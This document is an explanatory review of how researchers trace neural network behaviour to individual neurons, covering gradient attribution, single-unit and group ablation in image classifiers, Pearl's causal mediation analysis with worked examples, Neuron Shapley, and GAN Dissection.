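# Tracing neural network behaviour to neurons: attribution, ablation and causal mediation analysis

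## Neurons, attribution, ablation and mediation: the basic ideas

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word, through a long series of simple calculations. Training adjusts the network's numerical weights, often many millions of them, until the outputs are good enough, but leaves the intermediate results unexplained. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these results represent. Some of them study neurons, each of which is a single intermediate result, to find which ones matter for a given behaviour, such as labelling a photograph "Labrador retriever" or producing "she" after "The nurse said that". Attribution methods score neurons without changing the network. Ablation switches neurons off. Causal mediation analysis, which came from epidemiology and statistics, measures how much of an input's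 effect on the output passes through a neuron. Each method can produce a ranked list of "important" neurons, but the lists may differ because each method defines "important" differently.

### A small image classifier

The basic terms are easiest to see in an image classifier, such as one that sorts photographs of animals. Its input is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. The first layer has a set of small detectors. Each detector multiplies the pixel values in a small patch by its weights, adds up the products, replaces a negative sum with zero, and repeats the calculation at every position in the image. Each later layer applies its own detectors to the results of the layer before it. This design is called a convolutional network. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) pictures the results of one layer as a cube, with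 two axes for the position in the image and one for the channel, or detector. Each cell of the cube holds an activation, the value that one detector takes at one position for one input. Early layers detect edges, and later ones detect more elaborate shapes and parts of objects.

The word "neuron" is used in different ways. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) uses it only for a single cell of the cube. Researchers who switch neurons off usually treat a whole channel, at all its positions, as one neuron or "unit". This makes sense because a channel is computed with the same weights at every position. In a language model, a neuron is one of the numbers that a layer computes for each word. A direction is a weighted combination of neurons in one layer, treated as a single quantity.

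The last layer computes one logit per class, a raw score that can be read as the evidence for that class. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The logit is often a cleaner measure than the probability, which can rise merely because the logits of other classes fall. The gradient of a logit with respect to a neuron is the rate at which the logit changes when the neuron's value rises slightly and the other neurons in its layer stay fixed.

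Now suppose that two neurons near the top feed the Labrador logit: one that responds to floppy ears, with value e, and one that responds to snouts, with value s. The layers above combine them as

L = max(0, 3e + 2s − 4)

where L is the Labrador logit. On a photograph of a Labrador, e is 2 and s is 1, so L is 6 + 2 − 4 = 4. (The numbers are invented, but floppy-ear neurons exist. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues found several in GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, each tuned to a slightly different droopiness, length or surrounding context.)

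### What a neuron responds to, contributes and changes

To find out what the ear neuron responds to, a researcher can search many photographs for those that strongly activate it. But features often occur together in photographs, so a neuron that is active on dogs' heads may respond to the whole head, only an eye, or a certain texture of fur. Feature visualization addresses this problem by using optimization to create an image. Starting from random noise, a program follows the gradient and adjusts the pixels step by step until the image strongly activates the chosen neuron or direction. The features in the finished image are there because they raised the activation, apart from the influence of constraints that keep the image from filling with meaningless noise.

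Some neurons, which researchers call polysemantic, respond to several unrelated things. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found one in GoogLeNet that responds to cat faces, fox faces and car bodies. Such cases led them to doubt that neurons are necessarily the right units for understanding a network.

Even a perfectly clear picture leaves open whether the neuron matters for a particular output. The ear neuron could respond faithfully to ears and still have a weight of zero on its way to the Labrador logit. Attribution deals with this second matter. It is a score for how much a neuron contributed to an output, computed from activations and gradients in an unaltered network. The simplest version, which Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues used, is gradient times activation:

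attribution of neuron i = aᵢ × ∂L/∂aᵢ

Here aᵢ is the neuron's activation and ∂L/∂aᵢ is the gradient of the logit with respect to that activation. The score for a whole channel is the sum of these products over all positions. On the Labrador photograph, the ear neuron scores 2 × 3 = 6 and the snout neuron scores 1 × 2 = 2.

A researcher can also perform an intervention, which means setting a neuron or an input to a chosen value and running the rest of the network from there to see the effect. An ablation is an intervention that removes a neuron's information by setting the neuron to zero or another uninformative value. With e at zero, the sum 2 − 4 is negative, so L falls from 4 to 0. With s at zero instead, L falls to 2.

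For the snout neuron, then, attribution and ablation agree on 2. For the ear neuron they give 6 and 4. The gradient is the slope at the actual values, and gradient times activation extends that slope in a straight line all the way down to zero, whereas the real logit stops falling once the sum inside the brackets becomes negative. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues describe their own method as a linear approximation and grant that many attribution techniques of the time looked unreliable. They trusted attribution between adjacent layers, where the relationship is essentially linear, and trusted it least when it ran all the way back to the input. (Integrated gradients, a refinement, adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the actual value.)

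### The drug, the headache and the aspirin

Ablation shows that a neuron affects the network's output on a given photograph, but not how much of the difference in output between two photographs the neuron carries. For example, when a picture of a cat is replaced with one of a Labrador, the Labrador logit rises, and ablation does not show how much of that rise passes through the ear neuron and how much takes other routes.

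Questions of this form are older than modern neural networks. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, considered an exposure that causes disease partly by itself and partly through an intermediate variable. They showed that statistically adjusting for the intermediate variable, the most common way to estimate the direct effect, can give a biased answer. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, then defined direct and indirect effects in a way that also applies to nonlinear systems.

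Pearl's example is a drug that has headache as a side effect. Patients with a headache tend to take aspirin, and the aspirin may affect the disease in its own right, or strengthen or weaken the drug. Write x₁ for taking the drug and x₀ for not taking it, Y for recovery, and Z for the amount of aspirin. Y(x₁) is the outcome that a patient would have with the drug, and Z(x₁) is the amount of aspirin that the same patient would take with the drug. Aspirin is the mediator, a variable on the causal path from the treatment to the outcome. With E for the average over patients, the effects are:

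- Total effect: TE = E[Y(x₁)] − E[Y(x₀)]. This is the whole difference that the drug makes, with patients taking aspirin as they please.
- Natural direct effect: NDE = E[Y(x₁, Z(x₀))] − E[Y(x₀)]. Everybody gets the drug, but each patient takes only as much aspirin as he or she would have taken without it. What remains is the part that bypasses the aspirin.
- Natural indirect effect: NIE = E[Y(x₀, Z(x₁))] − E[Y(x₀)]. Nobody gets the drug, but each patient takes as much aspirin as the drug would have led him or her to take. Any change comes through the aspirin.

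This direct effect is called "natural" to distinguish it from the controlled direct effect, for which an experimenter prescribes the same dose of aspirin to everyone. A manufacturer who can eliminate the headache needs the natural version, because some patients will keep taking aspirin for other reasons, in varying amounts. The manufacturer wants to know whether the drug will still work among them.

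The direct and indirect effects do not in general add up to the total. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and for whom the drug works only in the presence of aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero, because at this patient's usual level of aspirin, which is none, the drug does nothing. If aspirin alone does nothing either, the natural indirect effect is zero as well, and yet the treated patient recovers. The relation that always holds is

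TE(x₀ → x₁) = NIE(x₀ → x₁) − NDE(x₁ → x₀)

where the last term is the direct effect of the reverse change, from drug to no drug. In linear systems this reduces to the familiar sum, TE = NDE + NIE.

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied the scheme to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. A change of input replaces the drug, the model's output replaces recovery, and a neuron replaces the aspirin, since the input influences the neuron and the neuron influences the output. The same substitution works in the imaginary classifier. Let x₀ be a photograph of a cat, on which both neurons are at 0, let x₁ be the photograph of the Labrador, and let the ear neuron be the mediator. The analysis then needs only four runs of the network.

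| Run | Ear neuron (e) | Snout neuron (s) | Labrador logit (L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat photograph | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Labrador photograph | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Cat photograph, ear neuron set to its Labrador value | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Labrador photograph, ear neuron held at its cat value | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The total effect is 4, the natural indirect effect through the ear neuron is 2, and the natural direct effect is 0. The remaining 2 comes from an interaction, because the snout neuron adds to the logit only when the ear neuron has raised the sum far enough. Pearl's relation still holds, since the direct effect of the reverse change is 2 − 4 = −2, and subtracting this from the indirect effect gives the total effect, 2 − (−2) = 4. The word "direct" is slightly misleading in a network, because it covers every route that avoids the chosen neuron, including the one through the snout neuron and, in a real model,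 routes through thousands of others.

The run in the third row is an example of activation patching, which replaces an activation with its value on a different, chosen input. Some researchers use "indirect effect" more loosely than Pearl. The survey *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for the change in any output measure when a neuron is switched from its natural value to an alternative one. The alternative can be the neuron's value on another input, an average over many inputs, or zero. In this sense, an ablation also measures an indirect effect.

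### Patients, brains and networks

Natural effects depend on outcomes that cannot be observed in an ordinary clinical trial. Y(x₀, Z(x₁)) is the outcome for a patient who does not take the drug but takes as much aspirin as the drug would have prompted. To learn how much aspirin that is, a doctor has to give the patient the drug, and the patient is then no longer untreated. Robins and Greenland showed that even a randomized crossover trial, in which each participant receives both treatments in turn, cannot separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions. The underlying difficulty is that nobody can observe what would have happened to the same person under a different treatment, which statisticians call the fundamental problem of causal inference.

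Vig and colleagues point out that this problem doesn't arise for networks, because an experimenter can produce the output for the same input under any intervention. Nothing carries over from one run to the next, so the four rows of the table are like four observations of one patient at the same moment. The effects are therefore exact for a given pair of inputs, and the remaining statistical question is whether the chosen inputs are typical of those that matter.

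Jones and Kording (2019), in *Quantifying the role of neurons for behavior is a mediation question*, argue that most of systems neuroscience aims to measure mediation, the part that neurons play in the causal chain from stimulus to behaviour, but that its usual experiments cannot reveal it. If the only variables were a stimulus s, a recorded activity r and a behaviour b, and s affected b only through r, the effect of r on b would be the covariance of s and b divided by the covariance of s and r. But experimenters record only a tiny proportion of all neurons. The stimulus may also affect behaviour through unrecorded neurons, and the estimate can then be off by any amount.

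Recordings have since become much larger, but the objection still applies. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) pooled data from 12 laboratories, 139 mice and 699 probes. It reports 75,708 well-isolated neurons, an average of 108 per probe, so each animal contributed only a sparse sample. It also cites earlier studies in which experimenters silenced brain regions thought to be involved in a decision and saw little change in behaviour.

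Jones and Kording say four kinds of evidence together make a claim of mediation believable: the neurons' activity correlates with both the stimulus and the behaviour, inactivating the neurons stops the behaviour, activating them produces it, and no parallel stream carries the same activity. They consider such experiments rare and generally not feasible in mammals. Optogenetics, which switches neurons on or off with light, has made some possible. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) cites, for example, work in rodents that traced specific memories, typically of a frightening place, to particular neurons.

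The first three kinds of evidence are easy to obtain in an artificial network, for reasons listed in Olah's essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021). Researchers can record every neuron without noise on as many inputs as they like, and they can set any neuron to any value. Different laboratories can also study the same neuron, such as unit 447 of layer 4c in InceptionV1 (another name for GoogLeNet), which researchers know as a car detector. Each mouse, by contrast, has its own neurons. Exclusion is still laborious in artificial networks, because a large network has many parallel routes from input to output.

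Researchers were slow to adopt interventions, given how easy they are. According to Mueller and colleagues, much of the work of the 2010s relied on correlation: visualizations, heat maps over the input, and probing classifiers, which are small models trained to read some property, such as the grammatical number of a noun, from a network's activations. Vig and colleagues object that a probe can pick up information that the network holds by coincidence and never uses. In 2017 and 2018 a few groups began to intervene. Li and colleagues examined individual neurons in word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words. Giulianelli and colleagues used the gradients of a probe to change a language model's activations, and Bau and colleagues forced neurons on and off in a network that generates images. By 2019 researchers had applied the idea to machine translation. Mueller and colleagues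 credit the 2020 work of Vig and colleagues, which gave causal scores to neurons and to attention heads (the components that pass information between words), with making the approach widely popular. By then there was enough work on causal methods for Moraffah, Karami and colleagues (2020) to devote a survey to them, *Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning*.

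## Switching off single units in image classifiers

By 2018, researchers had found many units in image classifiers that respond to recognizable things, such as dog heads or bicycle wheels. That year, two groups switched units off to test whether the networks also depend on such units, and their results seemed to contradict each other. Much of the later work on ablation in classifiers has been an attempt to explain the difference.

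### Memorization and class selectivity

In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) considered two ways a network can come to label its training images correctly: it can learn what the classes look like, or it can memorize the label of each image. Only a network that has learned the classes generalizes, meaning that it also does well on new images. Memorizing should use more of a network's capacity, so damaging a randomly chosen unit should be more likely to disrupt something the network needs if it has memorized the labels.

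They shuffled some or all of the labels in the training data, so that a network could get the shuffled images right only by memorizing them. They used a small network for handwritten digits (MNIST), an 11-layer convolutional network for small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10) and a 50-layer network for photographs in 1,000 classes (ImageNet). They then removed more and more units in random order, without retraining, and measured accuracy on the training images. They removed each unit by clamping its activation to zero. In the convolutional networks, a unit was a whole channel. On CIFAR-10, clamping each channel to its mean activation reduced accuracy more than clamping it to zero, although one might expect it to be gentler.

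The networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy sooner as units were switched off. They were also more sensitive to random noise added to all units at once. Robustness varied among networks trained on correct labels too. Among 200 such CIFAR-10 networks with the same design, the five that generalized best withstood ablation better than the five that generalized worst. Across 192 CIFAR-10 networks with various training settings, robustness to ablation had a rank correlation of 0.914 with accuracy on new images (1 would mean identical rankings).

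The second half of the paper is the part that started the dispute. It asks whether units that respond mainly to one class matter more than others. Morcos and colleagues borrowed a measure from neuroscience, the class selectivity index:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_−max) / (μ_max + μ_−max)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_−max is its average activation on the other classes. The index is 0 for a unit that is equally active on every class and 1 for a unit that is active on only one. If a unit averages 3 on Labradors and 1 on every other class, its index is (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5.

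They then removed units one at a time and compared each unit's selectivity index with the rise in the network's error on new images. In the digit network the rank correlation was 0.095, close to zero. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to raise the error less. This negative correlation came mostly from the early layers and was absent in later ones. In the ImageNet network, removing selective units also did no more harm than removing unselective ones.

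Morcos and colleagues concluded that highly selective units may even be harmful, and that explaining networks by their most selective units, or by images made to activate single units, may be misleading. They noted that a unit with a little information about every class gets a low selectivity index, but repeating the tests with mutual information, which captures such information, gave similar results. They also noted that they had measured selectivity only for classes, not for features such as wheels or fur.

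Batch normalization, which rescales each unit's activations during training, made networks more robust to ablation and their units less selective. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, protected networks only until the fraction of units ablated exceeded roughly the fraction switched off in training. Beyond that point, networks trained on shuffled labels were again much more fragile than the others.

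### Damage to one class at a time

Within months, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. They agreed that removing a single unit hardly changes overall accuracy. But overall accuracy is an average over hundreds of classes, so it can hide a large drop in one of them. In a classifier with 365 classes, if removing a unit lowered accuracy by 50 percentage points on one class and did not change it on the others, the average would fall by only 0.14 points. Zhou and colleagues therefore recorded the drop for each class separately and used the largest as a second measure of a unit's importance.

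One of the networks was AlexNet, an early convolutional classifier, trained on Places, a collection of photographs in 365 scene classes. One unit in its last convolutional layer responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Those two classes account for about half of the overall loss. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the units in that layer, removal lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Each removal slightly raised accuracy on a few classes, which also helps to keep the average steady.

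The largest of 365 drops is a risky statistic because some class will look damaged by chance, particularly with only 200 test images per class. Zhou and colleagues had a control that helps here. They removed a random direction instead of a unit by rotating the layer's activations at random, erasing one of the new coordinates and rotating everything back. Chance affects both cases in the same way, and removing units still damaged the worst-hit class more than removing random directions did.

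Removing sets of units had larger effects than removing single units. For each class, Zhou and colleagues removed the unit whose removal lowered accuracy on that class most, then the next, and so on. Removing five units lowered a class's accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing random sets of the same size made a negligible difference.

Zhou and colleagues confirmed that selective units matter less to overall accuracy, but found that they matter more to the class most damaged by their removal. They called selectivity a reasonably good predictor of a unit's importance to individual classes. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018), a review co-written by Barrett and Morcos, gave a less favourable account of the same result. It put the correlation at about 0.22 and noted that many highly selective units were unimportant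 even for single classes. A further test by Zhou and colleagues supports both interpretations. They trained a simple model to predict, from a unit's selectivity for each class, which class its removal would damage most. On units from networks not used in its training, the model was right 38% of the time, far more often than the roughly 0.3% expected from random guessing, but it was still wrong for most units.

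A similar split appeared in *AlexNet*-style fully connected layers, where every unit receives input from the whole previous layer. *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks* (2020) reports that deleting selective units reduced performance on the category they responded to and improved it on the others.

### Four units and a ski resort

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) connected what units detect with the individual classes that lose accuracy when those units are switched off. They used VGG-16, a classifier with 13 convolutional layers, trained on the same 365 kinds of scene. They focused on the last convolutional layer, which has 512 units.

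They first labelled the units with a method called network dissection. For each unit, they marked the image regions where its activation was in its top 1% and compared them with regions that a separate vision model had labelled as, for example, tree, snow or head. The score is intersection over union (IoU), the area that both regions share divided by the area that at least one of them covers. Each unit got the label with the highest IoU, provided it reached 4%, which is a loose standard. Unit 150 matched airplanes with an IoU of only 9%. But on ImageNet photographs, which the network had never seen, a simple threshold on the unit's peak activation separated airplanes from other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. The training labels included scenes such as "runway" and "hangar", but no label for airplanes themselves.

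The ablation experiment measured how accurately the network could tell one scene class from all the others, where chance was again 50%. Bau and colleagues set each unit to zero in turn and ranked the units by how much this reduced accuracy on that class. They ranked the units on training images and measured the effect of removing whole sets on held-out images, so a unit could not appear important merely through luck with those images. For "ski resort", the four most important units detected snow, mountains, houses and trees.

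| Units removed (of 512) | Accuracy on "ski resort" (chance 50%) | Accuracy over all 365 classes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not reported |
| 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important for ski resorts | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Four units thus accounted for more than half of the network's margin over chance on ski resorts, and 20 accounted for nearly all of it. The last row is more striking because the 20 remaining units could preserve most of the network's accuracy on this class on their own. The other classes behaved similarly. Removing the 20 most important units for a class left accuracy on it at 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

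Classes share these units. With 20 units for each of 365 classes and 512 units in the layer, the average unit is among the top 20 for about 14 classes. Bau and colleagues also found that the units with the clearest labels tended to be important for many classes. This may explain part of the 2018 disagreement. A snow detector is useful for recognising ski resorts, glaciers and mountain cabins, so it can be highly selective for snow without being very selective for any one class. The index used by Morcos and colleagues measures only class selectivity.

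(The same paper also removes and activates units in a network that generates images.)

### Networks trained to be less selective

All these experiments damage a finished network. They can show that the network relies on certain units, but not that it had to develop such units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested the second point by changing selectivity during training. Training normally minimizes a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are. They added a term to it:

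loss = classification error − α × (mean class selectivity)

The mean is taken first over the units in each layer and then over the layers, excluding the output layer, which has to be class-selective. A negative α penalizes selectivity and a positive α rewards it.

When ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network, was trained on a reduced version of ImageNet, a mild penalty on selectivity lowered mean selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy on new images from 51.6% to 53.6%. Accuracy was about the same as without a penalty when selectivity was reduced to 0.12, and fell below that level only when selectivity was about 0.10 or lower. In a similar network trained on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by about 2 percentage points. Even a weak reward for selectivity lowered accuracy, and a strong one reduced it to about 25% on the reduced ImageNet.

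Such a penalty might only move selectivity from single units to directions, or combinations of units, which the index does not measure. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched for the most selective combinations. The penalty made these less selective too, so most of the reduction was real, except in the last two convolutional layers, where combinations stayed almost as selective as before. In these layers, close to the output, information about classes was still present but harder to find by inspecting units one by one.

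The result does not refute the ski resort experiment, because an ordinary network can depend on its snow and mountain detectors even if another network could learn to classify images without strongly class-selective units.

*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) later examined why ordinary networks develop class-selective units. The study followed ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, through 90 passes over ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply during the first pass. It then fell back within a few more passes in the early and middle layers but stayed high in the last group of layers. Penalizing selectivity in the early and middle layers from the start of training permanently impaired the network, but the same penalty did almost no harm if it began after the first pass. Ranadive and colleagues suggest that selective units in those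 layers are left over from a crude strategy the network uses early in training.

They also removed channels from the trained networks, either most selective first or in random order. Random removal did more damage in the early and middle layers, but removing the most selective channels first did more in the last group of layers. The relative importance of selective channels therefore depends on the layer, and studies that pool all layers mix two opposite patterns.

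### Units that matter together

Removing one unit at a time has a more basic weakness. If two units carry the same information, removing either one changes little, and an experimenter may conclude that neither matters. Leavitt and Morcos suspected that this explains some of the conflicting results. They cite work by Amjad and colleagues in which selective units looked unimportant when removed singly but beneficial when removed in groups. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) likewise reports that some features are present in several units at once, which makes a network more robust to damage. (Later layers can also compensate for a missing unit.)

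The same thing happens with larger components. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) examines an image classifier with blocks that adapt their calculations to each image. In one version of the model, freezing this adaptation in a single block lowered accuracy by at most 0.23 points. Freezing it in all the blocks at once did a fifth to a third as much damage as disabling them.

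Testing every possible group of units is out of the question, because n units form 2ⁿ groups. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, turned to a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a team among its players. The units are the players, and the winnings are the network's performance V, such as its accuracy. The score of unit i is

φᵢ = (1/n) × Σ_S [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

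The sum runs over every set S of units that excludes i. The term in square brackets is the gain in performance when unit i is added to the units in S while all other units are ablated. C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of such sets of the same size as S, so dividing by it gives every size equal weight. Equivalently, φᵢ is the average gain from adding unit i when units are added to the network in random order. If two units do the same job and either is enough, each gets half the credit, whereas removing them one at a time would give both zero.

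Ghorbani and Zou chose this formula because it is the only way to divide the total performance among the units that meets three conditions. A unit that never changes performance gets zero, two interchangeable units get equal scores, and if performance is the sum of two measures, each unit's score is the sum of its scores on those measures.

The scores can't be calculated exactly for a real network, so they estimated them by sampling. The program removes the units one by one in a random order and records how much performance drops at each step. It stops once the network no longer works, because performance can't drop any further. After some rounds, it concentrates on the units that might still belong among the top 100. Each of these two shortcuts made the method about ten times faster. To ablate a channel, they fixed its output at its mean over a set of images, which preserves the average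 signal to later layers. Morcos and colleagues had found this more damaging than setting the output to zero, so the two studies' numbers are not directly comparable.

The main test used Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier with 17,216 channels below its output layer. Removing the ten highest-scoring channels lowered overall accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random channels had no effect. In the ski resort case, removing 20 units barely changed overall accuracy, but Bau and colleagues had chosen units in a late layer that mattered for one class. Ghorbani and Zou chose units that mattered for all classes together, in any layer. Many of these were in early layers and responded to simple features such as vertical stripes or the contrast between black and white.

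The method also found class-specific units when Ghorbani and Zou measured performance by accuracy on a single class and set aside the channels that mattered most overall. For zebras, one unit responded to diagonal stripes. For dumbbells, one responded to the shape of a dumbbell and another to people with visible arms, presumably because the two often appear in the same photographs. Removing 40 such channels sharply reduced accuracy on that class but left overall accuracy intact. In the four classes shown, ranking channels by Shapley score was better at finding those whose removal reduced accuracy than ranking them by the effect of removing each one alone. It was also better than conductance, an attribution method derived from integrated gradients. Removing the top 20 channels for "carousel" reduced accuracy on that class to 8% with the Shapley ranking and to 40% with the conductance ranking.

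Some units had negative scores, meaning the network did better without them. In a classifier that predicts gender from photographs of faces, removing the units with the most negative scores raised accuracy on Black women from 54.7% to 81.9%, with only a small loss on the original test images. Even with the shortcuts, the method takes a lot of computation. It also averages each unit's contribution over a huge number of combinations, so the score doesn't show which other units it works with. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) extends the approach to outputs with many dimensions, such as images, by giving each unit a score for every part of the output.

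### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Most recent experiments remove groups of units and compare the damage with that caused by removing random or matched groups. They tend to support the claim that selective units matter for what they are selective for. None of them overturns the finding that a unit's class selectivity is a poor guide to its effect on overall accuracy. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) still lists the results of Morcos and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues side by side.

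*Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) comes closest to a clear demonstration. Its model arranges units on a sheet so that those with similar responses lie near each other, as in the brain's cortex. Suppressing the top 10% of face-selective units impaired face recognition, while suppressing regions selective for bodies, scenes or objects left it almost intact. But a model designed to group similar units together may be easier to damage selectively than an ordinary classifier.

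The pattern also appears outside images. In an audio model, *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) removed 26 neurons that responded to both classical music and jazz. This affected classification more than removing random neurons did, and it improved the results for country and pop. The improvement resembles the earlier finding that a unit can help its own class at the expense of others.

In language models, the effect of ablating selected neurons seems to depend on the size of the network. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) examined neurons that distinguish the senses of an ambiguous word, such as "match" or "light". In models of up to 345 million weights, ablating about 50 of these neurons changed the predictions three to five times as much as ablating matched groups. In models of 12 to 13 billion weights, the ratio was only 1.2 to 2.1. The absolute effects were small in all the models.

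That decline is hard to reconcile with a theory from the same year. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) studied neurons whose activations match across separately trained models, in both language and vision. As models grow, these shared neurons become more selective and more numerous, but their share of all neurons shrinks. They propose that networks reserve single-purpose neurons for the features that reduce error most. If so, selective neurons should be unusually important, and one might expect the gap to widen in larger models. However, the two studies define selectivity differently, so they may not be describing the same neurons.

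Selectivity may also not be the best thing to measure, because it depends only on what activates a unit, and a very active unit can even count against a class. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) used integrated gradients to score the contributions of ResNet-50's channels. They then used a second, smaller network to find groups of channels that tend to contribute together. For each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, they removed the strongest channels from the group most closely associated with the class, and did the same with groups based on activations alone. The groups based on contributions needed fewer removals to wipe out accuracy on the class. For "black widow", removing 2% of the channels greatly reduced accuracy on the spider and left the other classes largely unaffected.

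## Removing and inserting objects in generated images: GAN Dissection

Switching off a snow detector in a classifier lowers a score, such as its accuracy on ski resorts, whereas switching off a unit in a network that generates images visibly changes the picture. If a set of units produces trees, switching those units off should remove the trees, and forcing them on may add more trees. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) tested this on networks that generate churches, kitchens, bedrooms and other scenes.

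### The generator

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator G turns a list of random numbers, z, into an image. The discriminator D receives either a generated image or a real photograph x, and estimates the probability that it is a photograph. De Mitri, Wang and Huber (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, give the objective of the original 2014 design as

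V = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Training adjusts the discriminator to raise V by giving photographs a high probability and generated images a low one. It adjusts the generator to lower V by producing images that the discriminator rates as photographs. After training, the generator produces images without the discriminator.

Bau and colleagues studied Progressive GANs, which start training on small images and add layers for larger ones. Each generator was trained on only one type of scene, without object labels. Most of the experiments took place in the fourth layer, which has 512 units. Each unit has an 8 × 8 grid of activations, and the finished image has 256 × 256 pixels, so each grid position corresponds roughly to a 32 × 32 block of pixels.

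A generator computes its units' activations before it produces the image, so a unit cannot be detecting anything in that image. If a unit is active wherever a lampshade appears, it may be part of the calculation that draws the lampshade.

### Matching units to objects

The first step, dissection, also produced the labels for the scene classifier's snow and airplane units. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method for classifiers, using images with pixel-by-pixel labels for most objects, parts and materials. People found 194 of the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer interpretable. They accepted the automatic label for 71% of these units, and a label written by another person for 91%.

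Labelling single units would mean little if random combinations of units matched concepts just as well. To test this, Bau, Zhou and colleagues randomly rotated the layer's activations, so that each new coordinate mixed all 256 units. The number of distinct concepts with a matching coordinate fell by 80%, although the rotated layer held exactly the same information. In this classifier, recognizable concepts therefore tended to correspond to single units.

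Generated images come without labels, so *GAN Dissection* relies on a segmentation model, a separate network that assigns each pixel to one of 336 object classes. The score for a unit u and a class c is again intersection over union:

IoU(u, c) = E[area of M ∩ S] / E[area of M ∪ S]

Here M is the region where the unit's activation, enlarged to the size of the image, exceeds a threshold. S is the region that the segmentation model assigns to the class, and E is the average over generated images. The threshold is the value that makes M most informative about S, as measured by their mutual information divided by their joint entropy.

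In a generator of dining rooms, unit 65 of the third layer matched tables with an IoU of 0.34. If the unit's active region and the tables covered equally large areas, about half of each would lie inside the other. The match is rough, but the unit was not tied to one pattern of pixels, since the tables differed in colour, material, shape and viewing angle. In the same layer, 31 of the 512 units matched tables or parts of tables. In a generator of living rooms, 65 units in the fourth layer matched sofas.

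Most such units were in the middle of the network. The first layer of the living-room generator had almost none, layers 4 to 7 had many, and from layer 10 on the units matched materials, edges and colours. In classifiers, by contrast, most object detectors are near the output.

To check the labels, Bau and colleagues showed people the image patches that most activated each of the 512 units in the fourth layer of the living-room generator, and asked them to describe the patches in a word or two. For 201 units, at least half of the answers used the same word. The automatic method gave a confident label to 154 of these units, and 104 of those labels matched the word people used. Most of the other 50 were near misses, such as "ottoman" for "sofa" or "curtain" for "window". When other people rated the 154 labels, most raters accepted 149 of them.

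One of the five rejected labels was "ceiling", for a unit that people had called "sofa". They had seen only the 20 images that activated the unit most strongly, but across a sample of 1,000 images it was active mostly on ceilings. The 47 units without a confident label included one for the white bars at the top and bottom of some pictures, which the segmentation model has no label for. The check therefore supports the labels for units where people could agree on one, but they could not agree on the remaining 311 units, which make up well over half the layer.

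### Switching sets of units off and on

A unit that matches trees might only draw something that appears with them, such as the grass underneath, so in the second step Bau and colleagues intervened on the units. They ablated a set of units U by setting its activations to zero, and inserted U by setting its activations to a constant k. They could do either across the whole grid or only at chosen positions. The later layers then produced the image as usual.

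The measure of success is the average causal effect (ACE), a standard quantity in statistics:

δ(U → c) = E[s_c(image with U inserted)] − E[s_c(image with U ablated)]

Here s_c indicates whether the segmentation model finds class c at the position in question, and E averages over images and positions. Bau and colleagues divided by the usual frequency of the class so that rare objects could be compared with common ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that doors normally cover 2% of the image, 6% with the units inserted and 1% with them ablated. The effect is 5 percentage points, or 2.5 after division. Four of the five points come from insertion, so a high score doesn't by itself show that the units are needed for the doors already there. (The score also differs from an indirect effect, which starts from a change in the input.)

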